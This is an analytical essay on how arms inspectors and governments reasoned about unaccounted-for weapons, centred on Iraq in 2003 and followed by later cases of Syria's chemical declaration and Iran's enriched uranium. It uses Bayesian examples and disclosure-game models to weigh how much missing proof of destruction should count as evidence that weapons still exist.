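People who thought Blix was too lenient could point to how his tone changed. He demanded solid evidence in January, then spoke in February of the "beginning of a new attitude", although Iraq had given him little such evidence. Iraq had presented papers on anthrax, the nerve agent VX and missiles, but Blix acknowledged that it had written almost all of them for the occasion and that they were not evidence. It had suggested measuring the anthrax and VX ingredients it said it had poured into the ground in 1991, but his experts doubted that anyone could still work out the quantities. It had also appointed separate commissions to look for leftover weapons and for documents. Blix said in the June interview that "nothing came of it".

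But Blix did not treat any of this as meeting the burden of proof. He told the Council on 14 February that the papers contained no new evidence and closed no open issues. On 19 March he acknowledged that Iraq had since sent several more letters, but said they contained only limited new information that would help. He reported Iraq's efforts separately because cooperation was itself a test under resolution 1284.

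Iraq made a more useful offer on 12 February, when it sent UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in the secret destruction of chemical weapons in 1991. The lack of evidence about that destruction was an important reason so many chemicals were unaccounted for, and these people could describe what they had done. Blix counted the list as cooperation on substance.

A more serious criticism is that Blix was slow to arrange interviews outside Iraq, where witnesses might have spoken freely. Resolution 1441 authorised him to take scientists and their families abroad. In December he told PBS NewsHour that this would be difficult, because relatives who stayed behind might be in danger and the government could destroy whatever a scientist had been working on as soon as he left. These were real problems, and UNMOVIC could not take people out of the country without their consent. But Blix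 did not tell the Council until 7 March that he would shortly request such interviews, and in June he described interviews as the most promising way in which inspections could have made progress.

Blix later wondered whether he had asked too much of Iraq. In 2010 he told the British inquiry into the war that he had thought the Iraqis were very good bookkeepers, so he became suspicious when their figures did not add up. He had relied on this belief in his report of 7 March 2003, which argued that a government able to name the people who carried out the destruction surely also had records of the quantities destroyed. By 2010 he accepted that Iraqi bookkeeping had perhaps not been so good, especially at the end of the Gulf War, when people buried things in a hurry without recording them.

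He also told the inquiry that the material balance may have been too rigid, and that the enormous search for a few items was perhaps not worthwhile. Inspectors could have combined the figures with a judgement of the country as a whole, and given a "rebate" to a state that was open and reported carefully. This would probably not have helped Iraq much, since it had been neither open nor careful for most of the 1990s. It would also have made inspections less equal, because inspectors would have had to decide which governments deserved rebates, and the others would have accused them of bias. Blix recalled that the IAEA used to compare its inspectors to airport security staff, who check every passenger alike, rather than to police officers, who spend more time in areas with more crime.

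### Whether the Council could act on "unresolved"

Unlike a judge, who must rule for one side, Blix could report that an issue was unresolved. That was enough to keep the embargo in place. He told Arms Control Today that if Iraq failed to provide evidence, nobody could be confident that the weapons were gone, and there was no ground for lifting the sanctions.

Before deciding on war, the Council needed to know how likely it was that Iraq had weapons. The term "unresolved" did not indicate this, and it covered very different cases. UNMOVIC had identified about 100 unresolved issues, which it grouped into 29 clusters. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance that weapons remained in one cluster, a 30 percent chance in another and a 70 percent chance in a third. Blix would have called all three unresolved, but a government that wanted to act only above 50 percent would have needed to know which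 clusters were above that threshold.

Blix gave no such probabilities. He explained on 14 February that inspectors must base their reports on evidence they can examine themselves and present publicly. He said that governments, which had sources that inspectors lacked, were convinced that weapons existed. Because he was cautious, each government made its own estimate, but an estimate from Blix might have been worse than none. If he had told the Council in December 2002 that he thought Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, he would have lent the UN's authority to a belief that turned out to be wrong.

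UNMOVIC's document on clusters of unresolved issues gave the Council more information without giving probabilities. For each cluster, it set out Iraq's account and UNSCOM's earlier findings, explained whether evidence was missing or contradicted Iraq's account, and suggested what Iraq could do to settle the matter. A government could then see that, for example, a missing inventory was less worrying than a record that contradicted Iraq's declaration. But the document is dated 6 March, twelve days before the inspectors left, so governments had little time to use it.

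Some proposed that the Council set deadlines for particular issues. Under one plan, UNMOVIC might have tried to settle anthrax and VX in March and Iraq's unmanned aircraft in April. Blix did not recommend deadlines in his work programme, but he told the Council on 19 March that it could set them, and that the results would still depend on Iraq's cooperation. Deadlines would have given the Council fixed dates for decisions, but Iraq still could not have produced records it had destroyed or never made.

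Some issues might therefore have remained unresolved however long the inspections lasted, as Blix acknowledged in the interview with Arms Control Today. He said that after a few more months, Iraq might have been cooperating better while many items were still unaccounted for. The United States might then have declared that time was up, while other governments saw no remaining problem. His alternative to war was containment, which meant continuing to inspect and restrict Iraq so that it could not rebuild its weapons programmes. UNMOVIC likewise suggested that reinforced monitoring might make up for questions that nobody could answer. Blix admitted that the Security Council might grow tired of containment and become less vigilant, but he thought people should weigh this risk against the deaths and destruction of a war.

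Containment would have let the Council act without deciding whether the weapons existed and change course if new evidence appeared, whereas an invasion could not be undone if the weapons turned out not to exist. But leaving the question open also did harm, much of it to ordinary Iraqis. Blix told the Council on 27 January that the sanctions had taken "a severe toll" before the oil-for-food programme gradually eased their effects.

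## Whether failure to account for weapons shows that they exist

Blix would not assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed, but the American and British governments did. In early 2003 they told the public that Iraq still had banned weapons, based in part on its failure to prove that they were gone. They also cited defectors, satellite photographs and intercepted conversations, but much of this evidence turned out to be wrong or misread. A government could make the argument from missing proof without any intelligence, against any state whose records are incomplete.

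### The argument of early 2003

No official set the argument out formally, but the speeches and papers of January to March 2003 contain all of its steps:

1. Iraq once had banned weapons, or the materials to make them.
2. If Iraq had destroyed them, it could have proved this and would have done so.
3. Iraq has not proved it.
4. Therefore Iraq still has them.

President George W. Bush relied on the first and third steps in his State of the Union address of 28 January 2003 (White House, *Excerpts from the State of the Union regarding Iraq*, 2003). He listed materials for more than 25,000 litres of anthrax, more than 38,000 litres of botulinum toxin and as much as 500 tons of chemical agents, as well as about 30,000 chemical munitions and several mobile laboratories. After each item, he said that Saddam Hussein had given "no evidence" of having destroyed it.

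The second step is clearest in a paper of the same month, the White House's *What Does Disarmament Look Like?* (2003). It gives three signs that a country has really disarmed: its top leaders have decided to disarm, its own institutions dismantle the weapons, and it is open with inspectors. "The true measure of cooperation is to answer questions without being asked," the White House wrote. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said on 23 January that if Iraq chose to comply, "we would know it". On 7 March Colin Powell told the Security Council that an Iraq committed to disarming would have produced thousands of pages of answers, instead of leaving UNMOVIC to compile 167 pages of issues and questions (White House, *Secretary Powell's Remarks at U.N. Security Council Meeting*, 2003).

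Wolfowitz also stated the conclusion as fact, saying that Baghdad "retains chemical and biological weapons and is producing more", according to the transcript in Fox News' *Paul Wolfowitz's Remarks* (2003). The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament on 10 March that the missiles Iraq was destroying were "only the tip of the iceberg" of its illegal weapons programme, as CNN's *Straw Addresses Parliament* (2003) records. Blix had used the same image in January about a few empty warheads, but he left open whether they were part of anything larger.

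In the House of Commons on 18 March, the prime minister, Tony Blair, called it "palpably absurd" to claim that Saddam Hussein had decided "in the last few years" to destroy the weapons on his own initiative. The British Iraq Inquiry quotes the passage in its 2016 report on the war. But Iraq's claim was much less absurd than that, because Iraq said it had destroyed most of the weapons in 1991, soon after losing a war and while inspectors were arriving.

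### Weak points in the first and third steps

The first step was broadly sound, because Iraq had certainly possessed chemical and biological weapons, but some of the quantities were not. Bush's anthrax figure was the amount that Iraq could have produced from its materials, and nobody had established that it produced that much. For the munitions, he made a rough estimate sound like a count by subtracting the 16 that inspectors had recently found from an intelligence estimate of "upwards of 30,000" and saying that Iraq had not accounted for "the remaining 29,984".

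Iraq had also provided some evidence, though not enough to settle the main questions. It said it had destroyed 1.5 tons of the nerve agent VX and disposed of the decomposed residue in a particular area. The Iraqi foreign minister, Naji Sabri, wrote in a reply to Powell that UNSCOM had confirmed the presence of such residue but could not determine how much VX it came from. Iraq's UN ambassador forwarded the reply in *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General* (Aldouri, 2003). The residue was evidence that Iraq had destroyed some VX, but it did not show whether Iraq had destroyed all of it.

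Powell's speech of 7 March shows how easily a speaker can move from saying that evidence is missing to saying that weapons exist. He described the R-400 aerial bombs. Iraq had changed its production figure for them from 1,200 to 1,550, UNSCOM could not calculate the true total, and UNMOVIC could not "discount the possibility" that some filled bombs remained. Shortly afterwards Powell told the Council that UNMOVIC's document "conclusively shows" that Iraq could still make such weapons, and that it still had tens of thousands of delivery systems.

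### How much missing proof should count

The second step is the weakest because it assumes that a state that has destroyed its weapons will have the evidence to prove it. The strength of the argument depends on how often that is true.

In a hypothetical group of 200 states that once had banned weapons, half are hiding them and half have destroyed them. Before seeing any evidence, an observer should give even odds that a particular state is hiding weapons. Of the 100 hiding states, 95 cannot produce convincing proof of destruction and the other five fake it. If only 10 of the 100 disarmed states lack proof, then 95 of the 105 states without proof are hiding weapons, so a state without proof is about 90 percent likely to be hiding them.

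Now suppose the disarmed states destroyed their weapons in secret, kept few records and buried the pieces, so that 80 of these states lack proof that they disarmed. The total number of states without proof rises to 175, and the 95 states hiding weapons make up only 54 percent of it.

Bayes' rule gives the same results in terms of odds. Let $H$ be the claim that the state is hiding weapons, $D$ the claim that it has destroyed them, and $N$ the fact that it has no convincing proof:

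$$\frac{P(H \mid N)}{P(D \mid N)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(N \mid H)}{P(N \mid D)}.$$

The last fraction measures how much the missing proof should count as evidence of hidden weapons. It is 95/10, or 9.5, in the first example and 95/80, or about 1.2, in the second. If it were 1, missing proof would give the observer no reason to change their estimate. The table shows the effect on observers who start with different estimates of the probability that the state is hiding weapons.

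| Estimate before considering the missing proof | If 10% of disarmed states lack proof | If 80% of disarmed states lack proof |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 23% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 90% | 99% | 91% |

These percentages are illustrations, but Iraq's position in 2003 was much closer to the right-hand column. Iraq had destroyed the weapons secretly, and some of the chemicals had soaked into the ground twelve years earlier. Iraq would have struggled to show how much was gone whether it had destroyed all of the weapons or only some of them.

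Iraq was to blame for the missing evidence, so it was fair for the Council to count doubt against it when considering whether to lift the embargo. But Iraq's blame didn't make it more likely that the weapons still existed.

### When silence gives a party away

Courts sometimes draw an adverse inference, concluding that missing evidence would have gone against the party that failed to produce it. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and the shop kept them. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should presume it was of the finest quality and value it accordingly. The presumption was reasonable because the goldsmith could have produced the stones if they were cheap. If a thief had taken them from the shop, the goldsmith's failure to produce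 them would not have been evidence of their value.

American federal courts make a similar distinction when a party loses electronic records that it had a duty to keep. Since 2015, a judge may not tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable unless the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

Even when a state deliberately hides records, inspectors cannot be sure what the records would have shown. Iraqi files from 1991 might have shown which foreign companies had supplied the weapons programmes, or which officials had lied to inspectors. Iraq could have had good reason to withhold them even if they also proved that the weapons were gone.

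Economists have studied the same problem with disclosure games, in which one side holds evidence and decides whether to show it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyse sellers who know how good their products are and can either prove it or say nothing.

The same reasoning applies to weapons. Suppose four states have kept 0, 100, 200 and 300 missiles. Each has an unforgeable record of its true number, and each wants inspectors to believe that it has as few missiles as possible. If all four stay silent, inspectors will assume that each has the average, 150. The state with no missiles will therefore show its record. The average for the other three is 200, so the state with 100 does better to show its record as well. That leaves an average of 250, so the state with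 200 also shows its record, and inspectors then know that the silent state has 300.

Powell and Wolfowitz reasoned about Iraq as if it were in this situation. But the result depends on everyone knowing that each state has a record to show. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers company managers who may have nothing to disclose, so investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

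Suppose each of the four states has an 80 percent chance of having lost its record. The states with 0 and 100 missiles are now silent only if they have lost their records, while those with 200 and 300 are always silent. For a silent state, inspectors should expect on average

$$\frac{(0.8 \times 0) + (0.8 \times 100) + 200 + 300}{0.8 + 0.8 + 1 + 1} \approx 161 \text{ missiles}.$$

Inspectors can't distinguish a silent state with 200 missiles from one that has lost its records, so they will expect it to have about 161. That is barely more than the 150 they would have assumed before anyone had a chance to speak, and the state with 200 missiles no longer has a reason to come forward. The chance that a silent state has no missiles falls only slightly, from 25 to 22 percent. If the chance of losing a record were 10 percent instead, the expected number would be about 254, and the chance of no missiles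 would fall to 8 percent.

Hyun Song Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, examines how a listener should judge a party when unsure how well informed that party is. The more likely the party is to have the evidence, the more its silence should count against it. By that reasoning, Iraq's failure to hand over the Air Force document was more suspicious than its failure to supply an inventory of chemicals poured away in 1991, because an inspector had held the document, while Iraq may never have made an inventory.

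Two other assumptions in the games of Grossman and Milgrom matter in Iraq's case: showing the evidence does the party no harm, and the party wants everyone to think well of it. A state that has the evidence may still withhold it if disclosure would bring punishment or reveal a weakness to an enemy.

### Why a disarmed Iraq might have kept secrets

Political scientists who studied Iraq after the war found several reasons why it might have behaved suspiciously without having weapons to hide. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that a state that has broken the rules has trouble deciding how much to admit. A full confession may bring relief from sanctions, but it also proves that earlier declarations were false, which may lead to new demands and perhaps new punishment. When Iraq handed over its store of documents in 1995, for example, UNSCOM reopened conclusions that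 had been favourable to Iraq and asked for more proof, so an Iraqi official could easily have decided that honesty brought no benefit.

Braut-Hegghammer also describes how Iraq's leaders struggled to get their own officials to cooperate. People who had spent years hiding things from inspectors, in a country where mistakes could be fatal, did not immediately trust an order to be open.

One of the recordings that Powell played to the Council on 5 February fits this explanation quite well. In a call from 30 January, an officer at Republican Guard headquarters told an officer in the field that inspectors were looking for forbidden ammunition. The headquarters officer reminded him of a message to "inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas", and told him to destroy that message afterwards. Ten days earlier, after inspectors found the empty chemical warheads, Iraq had promised to search for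 any others. The call could have been part of that search, but the order to destroy the message suggests headquarters also wanted to hide something. This was possibly its worry that old munitions would turn up.

When Powell repeated the conversation, he made it sound worse. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4701st meeting* (2003), he said that headquarters had told the officer to "clear out all of the areas" and make sure nothing was there. The translation his own delegation had shown on the screen read "inspect". Sabri replied that any low-grade intelligence agency could have fabricated the calls, and didn't offer the innocent explanation.

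Gregory Koblentz (2018), in *Saddam versus the Inspectors*, puts more weight on the regime's security. The organisations that protected Saddam Hussein also hid weapons and documents, so inspectors who investigated the concealment came close to learning how he moved and who guarded him. The White House counted it as evidence against Iraq that Saddam's son Qusay controlled the Special Security Organization, which ran the concealment. On Koblentz's account, the same organisation would have wanted to keep inspectors away even after the weapons were gone.

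The Iraqi government's fear of spies had some basis. In his letter, Sabri accused the United States of using UNSCOM to spy on Iraq, and claimed that Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's former head, had acknowledged it. Sabri also explained Iraq's resistance to flights by American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, which Bush, Powell and Wolfowitz all treated as a sign of guilt. Iraq had asked the United States and Britain to stop their military flights over the country while the U-2s were in the air. Iraq accepted the U-2 flights on 10 February, five days after Powell's presentation.

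Another explanation is that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and its army was much weaker by 2003. After his capture he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors. If this is true, he could not safely prove to the Security Council that he had no weapons, because Iran would also have seen any public proof.

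But this doesn't fit well with what Iraq did in 2002 and 2003, when it readmitted inspectors and repeatedly announced that it had no banned weapons. A ruler who wanted to keep an enemy guessing would be unlikely to submit nearly 12,000 pages denying that he had them. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that Iraq was deliberately ambiguous. After his capture, Saddam also had an obvious reason to present a disastrous policy as a clever one. Fear of Iran may help to explain why Iraq kept inspectors out before 2002, but it explains much less of what Iraq did in the final months before the invasion.

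All these explanations became easier to support after the invasion, when investigators could read Iraqi files and question prisoners. In early 2003 nobody outside Iraq could have been confident of any of them. But the argument that an innocent state would have cooperated depended on all of them being very unlikely, and at least the fear of punishment and of spies was easy to imagine at the time.

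### South Africa's missing records

South Africa was the American government's favourite example of a state that had disarmed properly. President F. W. de Klerk decided in 1989 to stop making nuclear weapons and in 1990 to dismantle the existing ones. The White House praised South Africa for giving inspectors complete access, thousands of documents and open discussions with staff.

The White House did not mention that South Africa had also dismantled its weapons in secret. Kelley writes that South Africa had built seven nuclear explosive devices and taken them all apart by 1991, before any inspector knew about them. It also destroyed most of the records. Unlike Iraq, South Africa was not defying the Security Council when it did this, but the loss of evidence was similar.

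South Africa did not volunteer everything either. It gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material on 30 October 1991 but did not announce that it had made bombs until March 1993. In the meantime, according to Forden, inspectors wondered why it had so much highly enriched uranium in metal form, but kept their suspicions to themselves.

When inspectors tried to account for all of South Africa's uranium, the figures did not add up. The country had used an unusual enrichment process that left unexpectedly large amounts of material inside the equipment, and the IAEA had little experience with it. The agency stopped trying to calculate a balance for the whole country and concentrated on the daily operating logs of the plant that had made the bomb material. It also examined surviving fragments of the weapons' non-nuclear parts. It concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium was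 consistent with the programme South Africa had described. The full balance took 18 years to verify, but other governments accepted long before then that South Africa was disarmed.

South Africa had some advantages that Iraq lacked. It had kept the uranium from its bombs, so inspectors could measure the most important component, whereas Iraq had nothing comparable to show for anthrax poured into the ground. The plant's logs had also survived. Kelley also emphasises trust, noting that South Africa had chosen to disarm during a major political change and that its partners understood that it wanted to comply.

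South Africa also lacked full proof of destruction, so such proof was not what distinguished an innocent state from a guilty one. Its example better supports the claim that an innocent state will cooperate and let people speak freely. Iraq did much worse on both counts. But South Africa was revealing its programme to an agency it had invited, and nobody had punished it for hiding that programme, while Iraq faced sanctions and the threat of invasion.

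The White House's other two examples are less relevant. Ukraine and Kazakhstan had inherited their weapons from the Soviet Union, and the United States had helped to dismantle missiles and bombers there. Neither had to prove that it had secretly destroyed weapons years before. The White House had also chosen its examples from states that had convinced everyone. A state that disarmed but could not prove it would have looked like one still hiding weapons, so it would not have appeared on a list of successes. Wolfowitz's "we would know it" had the same flaw, because three cases in which people knew that a state had disarmed could not show how often they might fail to notice that one had.

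### What the inquiries found

The Council could reasonably demand evidence from Iraq, but intelligence analysts had to estimate whether the weapons existed. A burden of proof can't help with that, because it is a rule about who loses when the evidence is unclear. The post-war inquiries found that many analysts had nevertheless started by assuming that Iraq had weapons, and waited for proof that it did not.

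The commission that President Bush appointed to examine American intelligence reported on 31 March 2005 that analysts had "skewed the analytical process by requiring proof that Iraq did not have WMD" (twelfth conclusion, reproduced in OnTheIssues, 2005, *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*). Its next conclusion was that they had not questioned the hypotheses behind their judgements. According to the Arms Control Association, analysts presumed that Iraq was hiding weapons and so dismissed evidence to the contrary. Iraq's past deceptions had strengthened that presumption.

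Other investigators had already reached similar conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that the errors might have come partly from assuming that anything without "absolute proof of destruction" still existed and was active. PBS (2004) reported that the US Senate's intelligence committee blamed "group think". The committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, said that analysts had treated ambiguous evidence, such as purchases of equipment with both civilian and military uses, as conclusive.

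For example, in his presentation of 5 February, Powell showed the Council two satellite images of bunkers at Taji. In one, a truck that analysts identified as a decontamination vehicle stood nearby, which he took as a sure sign of chemical weapons. In the other, from 22 December, the truck was gone as inspectors arrived, which he took as a sign that Iraq had cleaned up. He thus treated both the truck's presence and its absence as evidence against Iraq. Blix replied on 14 February, in a passage that Aldouri quotes, that the images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity".

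The Iraq Inquiry found the same habit in Britain. It described an "ingrained belief" that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons and was successfully hiding them. That belief persisted even after inspectors found little, and it continued into the occupation. Neither the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produced the government's main assessments, nor policy officials examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any such weapons or programmes.

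Some leaders considered only later that Iraq might have destroyed its weapons. Within months of the invasion, Donald Rumsfeld said that it might have done so before the war, and The Independent asked whether he too was being "palpably absurd". Bertram (2004), in *Palpably absurd*, set Blair's speech beside his admission of 6 July 2004 that Saddam Hussein might have "removed or hidden or even destroyed" the weapons.

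### Whether suspicion was still reasonable

Defenders of the two governments reply that Iraq's record made it reasonable to assume the worst. Iraq had repeatedly deceived inspectors, and in 1991 the size of its nuclear programme had stunned American intelligence. In UNMOVIC's document on unresolved issues, Powell counted nearly 30 cases in which Iraq had failed to provide credible evidence, but also 17 in which earlier inspectors had found evidence that contradicted Iraq's claims. Such contradictions are a better reason for suspicion than missing paperwork.

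The suspicion also predated the Bush administration. The Washington Examiner's *Trust in Saddam*, an opinion piece, traces the demand for verifiable evidence to 1995, when inspectors uncovered Iraq's large deception campaign. It quotes William Cohen, President Clinton's defence secretary, who answered Saddam Hussein's claim to have no programme in 1998 with "We're saying, 'prove it.'" Pollack writes in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that the American intelligence estimate of October 2002 accurately reflected what analysts had been telling him and other Clinton officials for years. Even some of Iraq's generals were surprised when Saddam Hussein told them in December 2002 that the country had no such weapons, according to the Iraq Survey Group.

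This reply is persuasive as a defence of suspicion. Suppose a state that is hiding weapons has a 95 percent chance of making false declarations, while a state that has destroyed its weapons but fears punishment for past violations has a 50 percent chance. An observer who starts from even odds and treats the lies and the missing proof as independent evidence should be about 69 percent sure that the state is hiding weapons. That would be a good reason to send inspectors and keep restrictions in place. It might even have been enough to support war for a government that greatly feared missing a violation.

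Blair made an argument of this kind in the same speech of 18 March. He warned that one litre of anthrax contained millions of lethal doses and that 10,000 litres were "unaccounted for" (Hansard, 2003). He could have said that even a moderate chance of such a weapon reaching terrorists was intolerable. People who disagreed could then have asked how large the chance was and compared it with the dangers of war. Instead, he called Iraq's denial absurd, which implied to Parliament that the weapons almost certainly existed, though his evidence did not support that level of confidence.

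People can also easily count Iraq's old lies more than once. Someone who was 90 percent sure that Iraq had weapons because it had lied in the 1990s had already counted those lies. If 80 percent of disarmed states in Iraq's position would have lacked proof that they had disarmed, Iraq's failure to account for the weapons in 2003 should have raised that estimate only to 91 percent. The agreement of several governments also added less than it seemed to, because they were all looking at the same history.

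Until 1995 Iraq lied to protect a real biological weapons programme. But it also lied about when and where it had destroyed missiles that were in fact gone, so by 2003 inspectors already knew that Iraq could give false details in support of a true claim. An analyst could have compared how a disarmed but deceitful Iraq would behave with how an armed one would, and would have expected poor records, frightened scientists, hidden documents and grudging cooperation in both cases.

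## Two later cases: Syria's chemical declaration and Iran's enriched uranium

Iraq had destroyed most of the weapons it could not account for, but inspectors cannot assume the same of other countries. Syria declared a chemical stockpile in 2013, and over the next decade inspectors kept finding gaps and contradictions in the declaration. After the government fell in December 2024, they found some of the weapons it had hidden. Iran's case is still open. Inspectors knew how much enriched uranium Iran had until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. No inspector has verified the stock since.

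### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, in September 2013. A few weeks earlier, a sarin attack had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. An international operation removed them from Syria in 2014, and other countries destroyed them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the convention, confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

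From 2014 an OPCW team checked whether Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete. By September 2021, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), investigators' discoveries had led Syria to amend the declaration 17 times, and 20 issues were still open. Al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020) describes a facility that Syria denied having used, although the OPCW had evidence that nerve agent had been produced or put into weapons there.

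Even so, the inspectors concluded only that Syria's declaration could not be considered accurate and complete. They did not treat the gaps as proof that Syria had kept weapons. The OPCW was still using this wording in May 2026, in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By then it had resolved 7 of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014. It reported that the other 19 involved large quantities of "potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions. "Potentially" left open whether the weapons existed, much as "unaccounted for" did in Blix's reports. As with Iraq, hidden weapons were only one possible reason for an incomplete declaration.

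One of the open issues concerned an underground site called al-Nasiriyah 1, which Syria had declared as a former production facility. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit the site a month earlier. Such a strike can destroy evidence of compliance as easily as evidence of a violation, so the damage alone was no reason to trust Syria's declaration more or less.

### Evidence from chemical attacks

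The OPCW's member governments went further than its inspectors because they had different evidence, from chemical attacks that took place after Syria was supposed to have given up its weapons. In July 2020 the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, declare any chemical weapons it still possessed, and settle the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights under the convention.

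Syria's declared chemicals had left the country in 2014. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, states that Syrian forces dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun in 2017. If they did, Syria had either kept some sarin or its ingredients, or made more. That conclusion doesn't depend on how well Syria kept its records.

Suppose a government hiding sarin has a 30 percent chance of being blamed for a sarin attack during a civil war, while one with no sarin has a 1 percent chance, because investigators sometimes blame the wrong side. An observer who starts from even odds should be about 97 percent sure that a blamed government had sarin. In the earlier example of a state that secretly destroyed its weapons and kept few records, missing proof raised the same starting estimate only to 54 percent.

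This inference depends on investigators having identified the attacker correctly, and Russia has long accused the OPCW of political bias. Even if they were right, an attack in 2017 shows only that the attacker had some sarin then, not how much was left afterwards. Chlorine attacks are even less informative because chlorine has many legal uses. Syria broke the convention when it used chlorine in Douma in April 2018, but it could have done so without keeping anything from its old stockpile.

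### What inspectors found after the government fell

Syria's obligations did not lapse when Bashar al-Assad lost power, so his successors had to explain a weapons programme they had not run. They knew less about it than Assad's officials, but they had much better reasons to be open. Iraq's leaders had feared that each admission would expose an earlier lie, whereas the new Syrian government could use a hidden bomb as evidence against its enemies, and finding one might help Syria regain its rights.

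The OPCW had information on more than 100 places that might have been involved in chemical weapons work, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. Between March 2025 and May 2026 its teams visited more than 20 locations. Samples they took from decayed, buried barrels in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent, and further samples from January 2026 contained a second one.

The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors and Syrian teams discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reported that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, put the number at more than 70. He said the teams had also found ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing chemical weapons. In September, the American representative told the Security Council that the munitions resembled the rockets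 used at Ghouta and the bombs used at Khan Shaykhun, according to the United Nations transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

Syria corrected its declaration in June 2026. It added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, two storage sites, and the munitions, which it declared as empty. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July. In August inspectors confirmed that the stored items matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. They had not verified the destruction of any Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

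These finds prove that Assad's declaration was false, but they prove less about what he did later. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that a British diplomat told the Security Council the finds showed "unequivocally" that Assad had lied when he claimed to have no active programme after 2014. But an empty bomb in a store shows only that someone kept it. The attacks of 2017 are better evidence that someone was still making or filling bombs after 2014. The finds announced so far also fall well short of the large quantities of agent that the open issues might involve.

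The search continues. *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report by the Syrian state news agency SANA, says the OPCW's director general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states on 24 November 2026 that a team had identified more equipment that month, probably connected with making or using chemical weapons. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* quotes her as warning in October that the OPCW might have to cut its work in Syria because members, above all the United States, were paying their dues late.

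Some of the gaps will probably never close. Katoub told Arms Control Today that he did not believe Syria could reach "a 100-percent accurate declaration". Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, and after his fall Israel bombed what its foreign minister called "residual chemical weapons capabilities" when no inspectors were there to record what was hit. Even under the new government, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. A government that wants to cooperate can still lose things, but inspectors would have had good reason to suspect Assad's government if it had reported the same loss.

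The finds in May are hard to reconcile with the Russian representative's argument in September that the OPCW could have settled the Syrian case much earlier if it had acted in good faith. If the OPCW had closed the issues in, say, 2020 because nobody could point to a hidden bomb, it would have approved a false declaration. The inspectors were also right not to claim more than they knew, since they could not tell from the gaps where any weapons were or how many there were.

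### Iran's uranium after June 2025

Inspectors in Syria never had a reliable total to start from, but the IAEA had one for Iran. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, while bombs generally use about 90 percent. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, but that it did not mean Iran had one. Iran denies that it wants nuclear weapons.

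Inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost every day until 13 June 2025, when Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign that the United States later joined. Iran then kept them out of the bombed sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. That November, the IAEA told its members in a confidential report that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the nuclear material at the affected facilities (*U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Los Angeles Times, 2025). Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record, maintained through visits, seals and cameras, that lets inspectors rely on their last count without repeating it every day. Once the record is broken, inspectors know only what was there when they last counted.

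The IAEA asked Iran for a "special report" on where its nuclear material was, including the highly enriched uranium, and on the state of the damaged facilities. Iran's agreement with the agency requires such a report after events like attacks or earthquakes. This was close to a pure burden of production, because the IAEA asked for information rather than proof that Iran had no bomb. Iran replied on 11 November that any cooperation depended on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council. It let inspectors into several undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but they could not determine from these visits where the highly enriched uranium was.

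A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the same sites were hit again, according to Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán* (2026). In March Grossi said the IAEA believed a significant amount of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but the agency had not verified this. By June it reported that it could not provide any information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*.

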